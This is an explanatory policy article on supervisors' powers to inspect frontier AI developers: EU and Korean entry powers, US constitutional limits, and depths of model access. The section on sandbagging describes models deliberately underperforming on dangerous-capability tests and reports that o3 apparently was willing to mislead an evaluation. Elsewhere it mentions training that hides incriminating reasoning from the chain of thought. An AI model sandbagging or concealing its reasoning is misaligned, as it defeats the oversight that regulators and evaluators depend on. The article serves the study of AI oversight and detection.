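# On-site inspection and access rights for supervisors of frontier AI developers

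## What inspecting an AI developer means

Inspecting a frontier AI developer means that a public authority, or someone acting under its rules, examines one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by the computing power they use for training, or by their revenue or spending. An inspection can cover a company's premises, computers, records, staff and models. In an on-site inspection, officials are physically present at an office or data centre. An access right is a broader legal entitlement to see or use specified materials, systems or people, either on site or over a network. A supervisor is a public authority with standing powers to gather information from named companies and discretion over how to use those powers.

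Proposals of this kind are recent. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that regulators needed visibility into the development of frontier models, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and a model can spread quickly once it is out. It suggested registration, reporting, monitoring and whistleblower protection, and perhaps a supervisory authority that could punish non-compliance. Some of this has since become law. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the supporting evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. How much anyone can verify depends on what evidence exists.

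### From training run to release

A frontier model begins as a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data. The training software repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters the developer has built around it.

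During the training run, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The run also produces a training log, which records the settings, the data used, the loss curve (how the model's error falls during training), the hardware use, and often transcripts of the model's output. The developer normally keeps checkpoints and logs on systems it controls. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud host will also have records, at least of how much hardware it supplied and for how long. Those records could show that a large run took place, but not much about what it produced.

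Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. The developer also tests it for capabilities such as skill at hacking or knowledge of biological weapons. This stage leaves test questions, transcripts, scores and memos interpreting the scores. Outside evaluators may take part, often briefly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

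A developer's employees may use a model well before the public can, sometimes with wider permissions than any customer will get. This use leaves traces in usage logs, permission settings and incident reports, all of which the developer holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor might not know about such internal deployment by default. Partly for this reason, it calls for auditors to see how a company divides its computing power. A company that cannot account for its chips either does not fully understand its own activities or is hiding some of them.

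Outsiders can't send the model questions until it is released. Even then, they are testing it together with a good deal of surrounding software, such as filters, hidden instructions and access to tools. Seemingly small changes to that software can alter the risk without any change to the weights, so a test result can be out of date within days.

Staff can give inspectors evidence that isn't on any server, such as who objected to a launch, which test somebody quietly dropped, and whether people follow the written policy. Brundage and colleagues treat this evidence as a guide to how far to trust everything else, since a document is easier to interpret when the reader knows who wrote it and under what incentives.

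Developers keep many models and versions at once. Brundage and colleagues list multiple checkpoints, research models used only inside the company, preview versions for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and weights held in a data centre under a customer's control. An inspector could correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system held by the same developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues similarly that the law should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses.

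### Documents, models and buildings

A "right to inspect" can mean the power to demand documents, to use the model, or to be in the building. Drafts tend not to distinguish these powers, although a supervisor can have any one of them without the others.

Documents show inspectors what a developer did and why. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) coined the phrase "outside-the-box" access for access to this material, which includes code, training data, methodology, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. The material is limited as evidence because much of it is the company's own account of itself.

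An evaluator can check that account by using the model, though the depth of access varies widely. Black-box access lets the evaluator only send inputs and read outputs, though some developers also provide the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. White-box access lets the evaluator examine or modify the weights and internal computations, for instance by training the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. Charnock and colleagues place grey-box access between the two, with a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. They also distinguish access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed. This distinction is useful because a week of white-box access with no documentation may be worth less than a month of black-box access with the developer's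 own test results.

Researchers define "white-box access" differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, though typically not the training data, whereas Casper and colleagues class code as "outside the box". If a statute grants "white-box access" without defining it, a company could dispute whether its code is included. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also offers a rule of thumb for why companies resist: the stronger the access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

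In the spring of 2026, the European Union had its AI Act and an AI Office, but The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that officials still could not get access to the newest models unless a company offered it. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the European Commission about its Mythos model, but a Commission spokesman would not speculate on whether access would follow.

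Physical presence differs from the other parts of an inspection because it can serve the company as much as the supervisor. Charnock and colleagues list on-site review rooms and escorts among the safeguards a developer can insist on. The visitor reads the sensitive file in a locked room and leaves without a copy. Bank supervisors call any examination "onsite" if they gather private information themselves, even remotely. A reader who sees the word in a draft therefore learns little about where the inspection will take place.

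### The case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should not rely only on writing safety rules and investigating those who break them, because the rules cannot yet be written well. The technology changes too fast and the gravest risks are still speculative. He instead proposes supervision, which he defines as robust standing powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level outside the normal investigatory process. They can then do anything from giving informal advice to demanding changes or delaying a product launch.

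Wills would prohibit companies from training an AI model above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would first require regular reports, then make follow-up requests wherever something looked worrying. Early on, they might do little more than share good safety practices among developers. If serious risks emerged, they could hold back a release, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about capabilities inside a company before the public does.

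He acknowledges that supervision has drawbacks. Supervisors may become deferential to companies that can pay them far more than the state does. They may use their discretion arbitrarily, or so zealously that they hinder useful innovation, and a company may struggle to know what compliance requires. The supervisors' remit may gradually expand. A supervisor that holds developers' secrets also becomes a target for hackers.

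Nearly all of these drawbacks come from giving supervisors discretion, and only the last comes directly from giving them information. But access requires some discretion, because somebody has to decide which documents to ask for beyond the standard report. The realistic choice is how much discretion to grant and who reviews it. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that a government should supervise only where no other approach can achieve its aim, where the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the hardest to establish in advance, since it depends on whether the state can hire people who understand what they are looking at.

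### Attention or a desk

Michael Bennett, a former academic political philosopher who is now a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, starts from Wills's case and asks what form supervision should take. In his view, supervisors should receive information continuously, and the same people should study the same company for long enough to know its habits. Many people picture an official with an office inside the company, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but Bennett regards the office as an operational detail.

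Bennett wants constant light monitoring with occasional deep examinations, which would begin with how the company manages risk and go as far as re-running a surprising test. He gives several reasons. Companies learn to satisfy a predictable inspection while ignoring its purpose. Frontier developers are large and opaque, and their own engineers do not fully understand the technology. Most importantly, things can go wrong between scheduled visits. Safety testing today clusters around public releases, but Bennett expects the worst risks to arise earlier, when a company uses its most advanced unreleased model for AI research, so an inspector who arrived at launch would be too late.

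Such a regime is expensive. Bennett thinks it is affordable only because so few companies are involved, by his count three to six in the United States, and he accepts that it might become impractical if many more reached the frontier. He also concedes that supervisors would rely on the company to sort and summarise its own information, and that employees can always talk privately in person. He replies that every lighter form of regulation is even easier to evade. That comparison is fair, but these private conversations seem to be the best argument for the on-site desk he plays down, because a remote supervisor cannot request them. Bennett relies on regular meetings to pick up some of what is said.

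He proposes that supervisors should be able to see whatever materials the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on, in proportion to how much of the safety argument depends on them. Chains of thought come first, since companies have already shown them to outside evaluators. Logs of model outputs, with customers' identities removed, would also be useful, as would "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse. Full white-box access would become worthwhile as methods for reading a model's internals improve, and he thinks only this work should probably take place at the company's offices, so that the weights never leave. Training data would matter only sometimes, for example when checking whether someone had planted corrupt examples in it.

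He thinks supervisors will rarely want the training algorithm, which is among the things companies most want to protect. If he is right, the conflict over trade secrets is narrower than it looks. There is at least one plausible exception, because a developer could use a training method that teaches a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought, and a supervisor who read only the chains of thought would be falsely reassured.

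### Five questions for any access right

Two laws can both promise "access" and have almost nothing in common. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. Who may use it? The holder might be a supervisor's own staff, a licensed auditor (a private body that the government approves to assess developers) or an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company by agreement with it. When OpenAI made its offer to Brussels, the Commission had not yet decided which of its departments and agencies would receive the access.

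2. What does it reach? A right to examine a released model leaves out the internal variants, the logs and the people. A right to examine everything runs into what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem: the inspector has to confirm that nothing material is missing from what the company has shown.

3. What triggers it? Access might be permanent, or it might depend on a release, an incident or a suspicion. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a framework under which developers give the government their models up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that officials have published no criteria for it. She points out that export-control rules have long set public thresholds for encryption while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

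4. Where does the review happen? An evaluator might work over a remote connection, in a locked room at the developer's office or on government computers. The choice settles who must protect the weights, and to some extent who can watch the evaluator at work.

5. What follows a refusal? Until the summer of 2026 the Commission had no enforcement powers to fall back on if a company declined to open its model. As Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports, since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The American process, as De Mooy described it that same month, had no legal basis beyond government pressure, and the companies had probably worked out that resisting would cost them more than complying.

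## Powers to enter premises and demand information

When a company refuses a request, a supervisor needs the legal power to make it an order. The procedure is much the same in most industries. Officials send a written demand with a deadline. If the answer is late or looks wrong, they go to the building, ask questions and copy what they find. A company that obstructs them pays a fine, and a court can check that they stayed within their powers. South Korea's and the European Union's AI laws both now explicitly include entry to premises. The European law is much more detailed, so it is the better guide to how the steps fit together.

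### How officials compel an inspection

In July 2026 a European Union law called the Digital Omnibus added Article 75a, on inspections, to the AI Act. The article gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, inspection powers over certain AI systems. An AI system is a finished product such as a chatbot, as distinct from the model inside it.

The Office can ask for information by "simple request" or by binding decision. A company need not answer a simple request, but the Office can fine it for a misleading answer. Either way, the Office must state its legal basis, its purpose, what information it wants and by when. The article doesn't set a number of days, so officials choose the deadline. A decision must also tell the company that it can challenge it in the Court of Justice of the European Union.

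The Office may inspect premises without first receiving an unsatisfactory answer to a demand for information. It may also use both powers before opening a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Article 75a takes the Office's power to arrive unannounced from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a law on checking ordinary products for compliance.

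Once inside, officials may examine and copy books and data on any medium, and ask staff for oral explanations and record the answers. They may also seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires, which stops anyone from altering a file overnight. Sealing a room is less effective at an AI developer than at a factory, because engineers can reach the company's servers from elsewhere. Under the same article, the Office can also order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance. This power is probably more useful here, and the Office can use it without visiting.

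It is unresolved whether the Office can usually inspect a company without notice. Under the 2019 regulation, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to make its case before taking a measure against it, unless the matter is too urgent. The Omnibus extends this right to the AI companies the Office supervises. A company's lawyer could argue that an order to inspect is such a measure, which would make most unannounced visits unlawful. The more sensible reading is that the right applies to corrective orders, not to inspection orders, since otherwise the power to arrive unannounced would be nearly useless.

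If the company blocks the inspection, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if appropriate. The Office can impose a penalty for each day of refusal, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day. It can also impose a one-off fine, with the same ceiling as fines on model providers.

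Courts have a limited role before the visit. Where national law requires a judge to authorise entry, the Office must apply for authorisation, and it can do so in advance as a precaution. The judge checks that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful, and its ruling may well come after the officials have taken their copies and left.

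These powers resemble those the Commission already uses against cartels. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared them with competition law powers while governments were still negotiating the text. Cartel inspectors usually want emails and contracts, but an inspector at an AI developer may need to know which of several hundred training runs produced a particular model. The inspector won't be able to tell from a copy of the file server unless somebody explains it.

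### South Korea's fact-finding investigations

South Korea passed its entry power earlier and in far less detail. Its Framework Act on AI became law in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the world's first AI law of general scope to be fully implemented.

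Article 40, on "fact-finding investigations", lets science ministry officials enter an AI company's offices and examine its ledgers and documents. The ministry added this power in November 2024, on the same day that a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill. Asia Economy reported that lawmakers passed it without much discussion, in a five-hour meeting that dealt with several bills. The ministry told lawmakers that it had problems such as deepfake crimes in mind.

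The article appears to cover the safety duties for the most powerful models as well as the labelling of AI-generated content, including deepfakes. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes these "high-performance" models as ones that pass set thresholds, use cutting-edge technology and could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. A suspected breach or a complaint can trigger an investigation, and the minister can also order a company to suspend or correct what it is doing. South Korea's general statute on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, except where notice would let the company destroy evidence.

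The sanctions are weak. FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* gives a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. It lists three grounds for a fine: failing to appoint a domestic representative, failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, and disobeying a corrective order. Refusing to let inspectors in is not on the list. If the list is complete, a developer that turned officials away could be fined only if the ministry issued a corrective order without the evidence it had sought from the inspection, and the developer then disobeyed that order.

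Korean companies nevertheless feared the power. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported the concern that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and a government plan to soften the clause by decree. Asia Economy then described the draft decree as listing circumstances in which the Ministry of Science and ICT may skip an investigation. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. According to the International Trade Administration, a US agency that advises exporters, the ministry is also deferring investigations during 2026, except in exceptional cases. It has begun an early review of the Act, as MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports, so the clause may change before officials have used it much.

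Inspection is also harder when a developer is based abroad. A foreign company may need a representative in South Korea if, for example, its revenue was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, or it averages a million daily users in the country. The representative can be a law firm, and officials who entered a law firm's office in Seoul would find correspondence but probably no training logs.

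### Entry and the EU's rules for models

Article 75a does not let the AI Office inspect every frontier developer in Europe, because the AI Act regulates models separately from systems. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many kinds of task and go into many products. Providers of the most capable of these models must assess and reduce the gravest risks, and the Commission enforces those duties through different articles.

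Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers over model providers that are meant to escalate, starting with a demand for documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask for the documentation the AI Act already requires a provider to draw up, and for any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request if it gives reasons and needs the information for its own tasks.

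An Article 91 request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information requested, the deadline and the possible fines. The company's authorised representatives must answer or have a lawyer do so, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. If the documents are not enough, *Article 92*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission request access to the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

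None of these articles lets an official enter a building. The Omnibus did not change that, because it amended nothing between Articles 77 and 95, which leaves the whole section on model providers as it was. It did amend Article 75, which covers systems. The original Article 75 already gave the AI Office the powers of a market-surveillance authority where one company had built both the model and the system. The Omnibus made the Office's role exclusive, extended it to companies in the same corporate group and to AI in very large online platforms, and specified how inspections work.

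If a developer offers a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office can enter the developer's European premises to check whether the chatbot complies with the rules for AI systems. The office cannot use the same power to check whether the developer properly tested the model itself, for example for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The system rules that apply today include those on prohibited uses and transparency. The duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for some products.

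Article 75a limits the use of information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which literally covers the whole AI Act, including its rules for models. If the Office's officials found a damaging memo while legitimately inspecting a chatbot, they might therefore be able to use it in a case about the underlying model. But they must announce the subject and purpose of the inspection, and may examine only material relevant to their task. A company would surely contest an inspection that started with transparency labels and moved on to its weapons evaluations. It could also cite recital 33, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which bars the Office from using a general power to get round the limits on a specific one. That recital concerns powers over systems, so it doesn't decide the point, but it would help the company's argument.

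The same recital makes a geographical limit harder to avoid. The 2019 regulation refers to any premises that a company uses for its business, whereas Article 75a allows entry only to premises in the Union. The Office may also inspect remotely, but it cannot enter an American developer's offices in San Francisco, where most of the people and records are.

The European Commission has a wider inspection power under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 69, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, applies to very large platforms and search engines. Officials can enter the premises of the company and of certain other people who may hold relevant information. They can require explanations of the company's organisation, computer systems, algorithms and data handling, and question any member of staff. The Commission has adopted separate rules for carrying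 out these inspections. If a developer's chatbot is part of one of these platforms, the Commission might have powers under both laws, but according to recital 32 of the Omnibus, it can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

Without a right of entry for models, the Commission has to rely on information requests and model testing. These are arguably enough for most purposes, because the evidence is mostly electronic, a binding request can reach it anywhere in the world, and testing a model shows more than walking round an office. But officials can request only what they know to ask for. They can't copy records before somebody tidies them, or ask an engineer on the spot why a test disappeared. The developers' European offices probably hold little of this evidence for now, but the gap would become more serious if a developer moved its training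 or its safety team to Europe.

### Nuclear plants and banks

People who want stronger inspection of AI developers often borrow from two American regimes, whose legal texts are more specific than the comparisons usually suggest.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Section 50.70 of its regulations requires a plant's operator to let the Commission inspect its records, premises, activities and nuclear materials. On request, the operator must also provide rent-free office space close to the plant for the inspectors' exclusive use, where nobody can see or overhear them. Inspectors have "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have shown identification and complied with the security and radiation rules. The operator must make sure that its staff don't tell each other that an inspector has arrived,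 unless the inspector asks them to.

The ban on warnings would transfer easily to an AI company, but the access clause would not, because it is about physical entry. An inspector at a power station can learn a good deal by standing in the control room or looking at a valve, whereas at an AI developer the comparable information is reached through internal accounts. A bill that copied the nuclear wording might let an inspector into the office without giving them a login. To provide useful employee-level access, it would have to name the internal systems an inspector can use and say whether the inspector may search them or only watch someone else do it.

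Bank examination relies more on records and conversation. Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code empowers examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to examine all of a bank's affairs thoroughly and to put its officers and agents under oath and question them. A separate provision requires a full on-site examination of most insured banks every twelve months, or every eighteen for smaller, well-run ones. If a company affiliated with a national bank refuses an examiner, the bank becomes liable for a penalty for each day the refusal lasts.

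Testimony under oath would be a valuable addition at an AI developer. A company can work with lawyers to draft a document that is misleading even though every sentence in it is true. It is harder for a head of safety to mislead an examiner who asks directly whether anyone advised against a launch, because a knowingly false answer risks a perjury charge. Bank supervisors also have the staff to follow up. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned between 15 and 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The Comptroller's office tends to keep examiners permanently at the biggest banks, while British supervisors mostly do not.

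Both regimes depend on companies needing federal permission to operate. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence and a national bank needs a federal charter, so the regulator can make access a condition of being in business, and can ultimately threaten the business if the company resists. No American company needs federal permission to train an AI model, although Wills's proposal would come close to requiring it.

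### What the Fourth Amendment allows

An American supervisor would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects business premises as well as homes. Most of the rules for inspections come from three Supreme Court cases.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) began when a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the Supreme Court upheld his refusal even though the statute authorised the inspection.

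The warrant the Court required is much easier to get than one in a criminal case. The agency can show either specific evidence of a violation or that it chose the business under a general inspection plan with neutral criteria. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise. The Court also left an exception for industries with a long history of close government supervision, such as liquor and firearms, on the view that anyone who enters such a trade knows to expect that supervision.

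*New York v. Burger* (1987) set out how that exception works. Police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on businesses that dismantle vehicles, and found stolen cars and parts. The Court upheld the search. Where a business is closely regulated, it held, the government can inspect without a warrant on three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind its regulation of the industry.
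2. Inspection without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to make clear to owners that inspections take place under the law and what they cover, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court kept the exception narrow. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and hotelkeepers who refused could be jailed. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four. It held that hotels were not closely regulated, a status it had recognised only for liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotelkeepers therefore had to have a chance to seek review by a neutral decision-maker before being punished for refusing a demand. The city could provide that chance by using an administrative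 subpoena, a written demand that the agency issues itself and the hotel can challenge.

### An unannounced visit to a frontier developer

If Congress let a supervisor visit frontier developers without notice, *Barlow's* would pose few problems as long as the supervisor first obtained a warrant. Because there are only a handful of companies to cover, a neutral inspection plan could be very simple. For instance, officials could visit every developer above a set computing threshold at least once a year, on randomly drawn dates. A judge could approve each visit in private, and the company would learn of it when the officials arrived.

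A visit without a warrant is more legally doubtful. Its defenders could point out that the *Patel* majority emphasised danger, observing that running a hotel does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. A government that believed frontier models could help people make biological weapons would have a much stronger argument on this point than Los Angeles had. The industry's newness would not by itself rule out warrantless inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld such inspections of mines, the Court rejected a rule that would allow them only in industries with a long history of regulation. It gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry whose dangers would make such a rule absurd.

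Developers have good arguments that frontier AI is not "closely regulated". Nuclear operators worked under a dense body of federal licensing rules, whereas Congress has barely regulated frontier AI. If a single new statute could make an industry closely regulated, Congress could remove the warrant requirement for any business by passing an inspection law, which is roughly what it tried to do with the statute at issue in *Barlow's*. After decades of cases, the list of closely regulated industries in *Patel* contains only four. However, Justice Scalia's dissent, which two colleagues joined, argued that even hotels were closely regulated, so the present Court might define the category more broadly than the *Patel* majority did, though this is hard to predict.

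Even if frontier AI qualified as a closely regulated industry, the government would have to show that it needed to inspect without warrants. Its best argument is that an employee can delete a log or change a permission in seconds. But a warrant issued in private preserves surprise just as well, and a preservation order can forbid deletion in the meantime. Courts already allow entry without a warrant in a true emergency, which would probably cover the most alarming case, a dangerous model that is escaping the company's control.

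The requirement to limit inspectors' discretion is harder still to reconcile with supervision in Wills's sense, which depends on that discretion. *Burger* approves warrantless inspection only where the statute largely settles in advance what inspectors may look at and when. The junkyard law, for example, confined inspections to ordinary business hours and to records, vehicles and parts on the premises. Congress could write similar limits for AI, naming the kinds of records, the sites and the hours. But the company would learn from each limit where inspectors will not look. Warrants suit a discretionary supervisor better, since the supervisor can choose its targets within a neutral plan and a judge reviews the choice.

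Congress might try to avoid this problem by making access a condition of a licence to train large models, as it does for nuclear plants. The government would argue that a developer consents by accepting the licence. Developers would reply that consent means little when refusing would force them out of the industry, and courts do not automatically accept that a company has given up constitutional rights in exchange for a licence. The condition would probably be safest if it defined the scope of inspections in the detail that *Burger* requires anyway.

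Written demands for information face a much lower constitutional barrier than visits. An agency can issue a subpoena without showing probable cause, as long as the demand is relevant to a lawful inquiry, reasonably specific and not unduly burdensome. After *Patel*, however, it cannot punish a company that has had no opportunity to contest the demand. A bill that fined a developer for every day after a missed deadline would therefore be vulnerable to challenge if the fines began before the developer could get a hearing. A short window for objections, with a duty to preserve the records while a judge decides, would address most of that concern and delay the supervisor by perhaps a few weeks.

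## Access to model weights, source code and internal states

An examiner can learn what a developer wrote down by searching its office or demanding documents, but has to run a model to find out what it can do. How much the examiner learns from running it depends on how much access the developer gives.

### What an examiner can do at each depth

With the shallowest access, an examiner types in questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. This is enough to find obvious dangers. But nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so the result depends a good deal on the examiner's skill, as Charnock and colleagues point out. If the examiner has only the public product, its filters may also block answers the model would otherwise give, and its usage limits may prevent the examiner from asking enough questions for reliable statistics.

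A developer can offer much more than this without revealing the model's internals. It can show the raw chain of thought, turn off the classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content) and supply a helpful-only version of the model. It can also supply checkpoints from different stages of training, which help the examiner see when an ability appeared. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would still call this black-box access, because the evaluator cannot see the model's internals.

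Grey-box access is probably most useful because it adds the log-probabilities for each possible next word. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with B when the right answer is C. The log-probabilities might show that the model gave C a 45% chance, which suggests some knowledge of the subject that the answer alone doesn't reveal. Charnock and colleagues also count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access. The examiner supplies examples, the developer's system trains the model a little further on them, and the examiner tests the result.

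With white-box access, the examiner can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. The examiner can look for patterns that accompany lying, for example, or change the activations partway through and see how the answer changes. The examiner can also obtain gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the output, and train the model further, choosing what the training rewards. The developer can allow all of this while keeping the only copy of the weights on its own servers, by letting the examiner send instructions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

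Source code can provide evidence of the developer's intentions, which nobody can yet read from the weights. The training code can show what the developer rewarded and penalised. The code around the finished model can show how its filters work and which tools it can use. An examiner will also need some of this code to run the weights independently.

### A model that may be failing on purpose

Researchers call a model's deliberate underperformance in a test "sandbagging". Sandbagging is a good case for judging how useful each kind of access is, because the examiner can't trust the model's answers.

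An examiner might give a new model 200 four-option multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses and find that it gets 40% right, although its predecessor got 55%. The new model may have less knowledge of the subject, its safety training may have taught it to avoid the subject, or it may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

The examiner first rewords the questions and adds worked examples, and the score rises from 40% to 46%. With 200 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200), so the rise could easily be due to chance. A score far below the 25% expected from guessing would have shown that the model was deliberately underperforming, because it would have to identify the right answers to avoid them so reliably. A middling score doesn't provide that evidence, even if the model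 is deliberately underperforming.

The raw chain of thought might settle the matter if the model writes that it should miss some questions. If it doesn't, the examiner learns less, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. The examiner then tries the helpful-only version, which scores 44%. That makes refusal training a less likely explanation, but the helpful-only version might be sandbagging too.

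When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance (quoted in Uuk 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). METR also reported that it had only limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, METR had seen o3 behave in ways that suggested it was willing to mislead an evaluation to get a better result. Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. That is a little too strong, since clumsy sandbagging can show up in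 the scores, but METR could not have ruled out skilled sandbagging.

Fine-tuning gives the imaginary examiner much better evidence. The examiner trains the model on 100 correctly answered questions of the same type, none of them from the test. If the model's score then jumps to 75%, it almost certainly had most of the knowledge already, because 100 examples could hardly teach it so much virology. The examiner can check this by giving the predecessor the same training. If the predecessor's score rises only from 55% to 58%, the examples taught it very little. If the new model's score doesn't move, the examiner still can't tell whether it has the knowledge, because the training may have failed to bring it out.

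An examiner with access to the activations can look directly for signs that the model is holding back. The examiner first asks the model some easy geography questions, telling it to try hard on half of them and fail the rest on purpose. The examiner then trains a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe also finds the "failing on purpose" pattern during the virus test, and suppressing that pattern raises the score, the examiner has strong evidence of sandbagging. However, a probe trained on a model told to fail might not recognise a model that fails on purpose without being told to.

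None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden ability, but they make one much harder to hide. The ability would have to stay out of the model's answers, remain hidden through further training and go undetected in the model's activations. If the examiner finds sandbagging, the training code may help explain it. For instance, the code may show that the developer penalised correct answers on dangerous topics, which would suggest a poorly designed safety measure rather than deliberate deception by the model.

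Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging, but the evidence comes from models whose weights are public. At the start of 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model. Giving supervisors this access is therefore promising but fairly untested on closed models, where it matters most.

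Examiners also gain nothing from access to weights unless they use it. After the o3 evaluation, METR tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. It again warned that its setup was not robust to sandbagging, and an unreliable API made it hard to run one Qwen model at length. A supervisor with the legal right to inspect weights could end up in the same position if it lacked the staff, computers or time to do more than ask the model questions.

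### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies often describe these arrangements loosely, so Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels. Each includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its chain of thought, use checkpoints and helpful-only versions, switch filters off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), topics left out of the training data, how the filters work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
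| AL2 | Fine-tune it on chosen examples, change how it picks words, see log-probabilities and classifier responses | Tool configurations, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Read and change activations, use gradients, set its own training objective, examine the filters directly | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

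They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a much larger jump or when the release decision depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today without serious security risks.

The levels are meant to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match one of their levels to each of these, but admit that the Code can be read in other ways.

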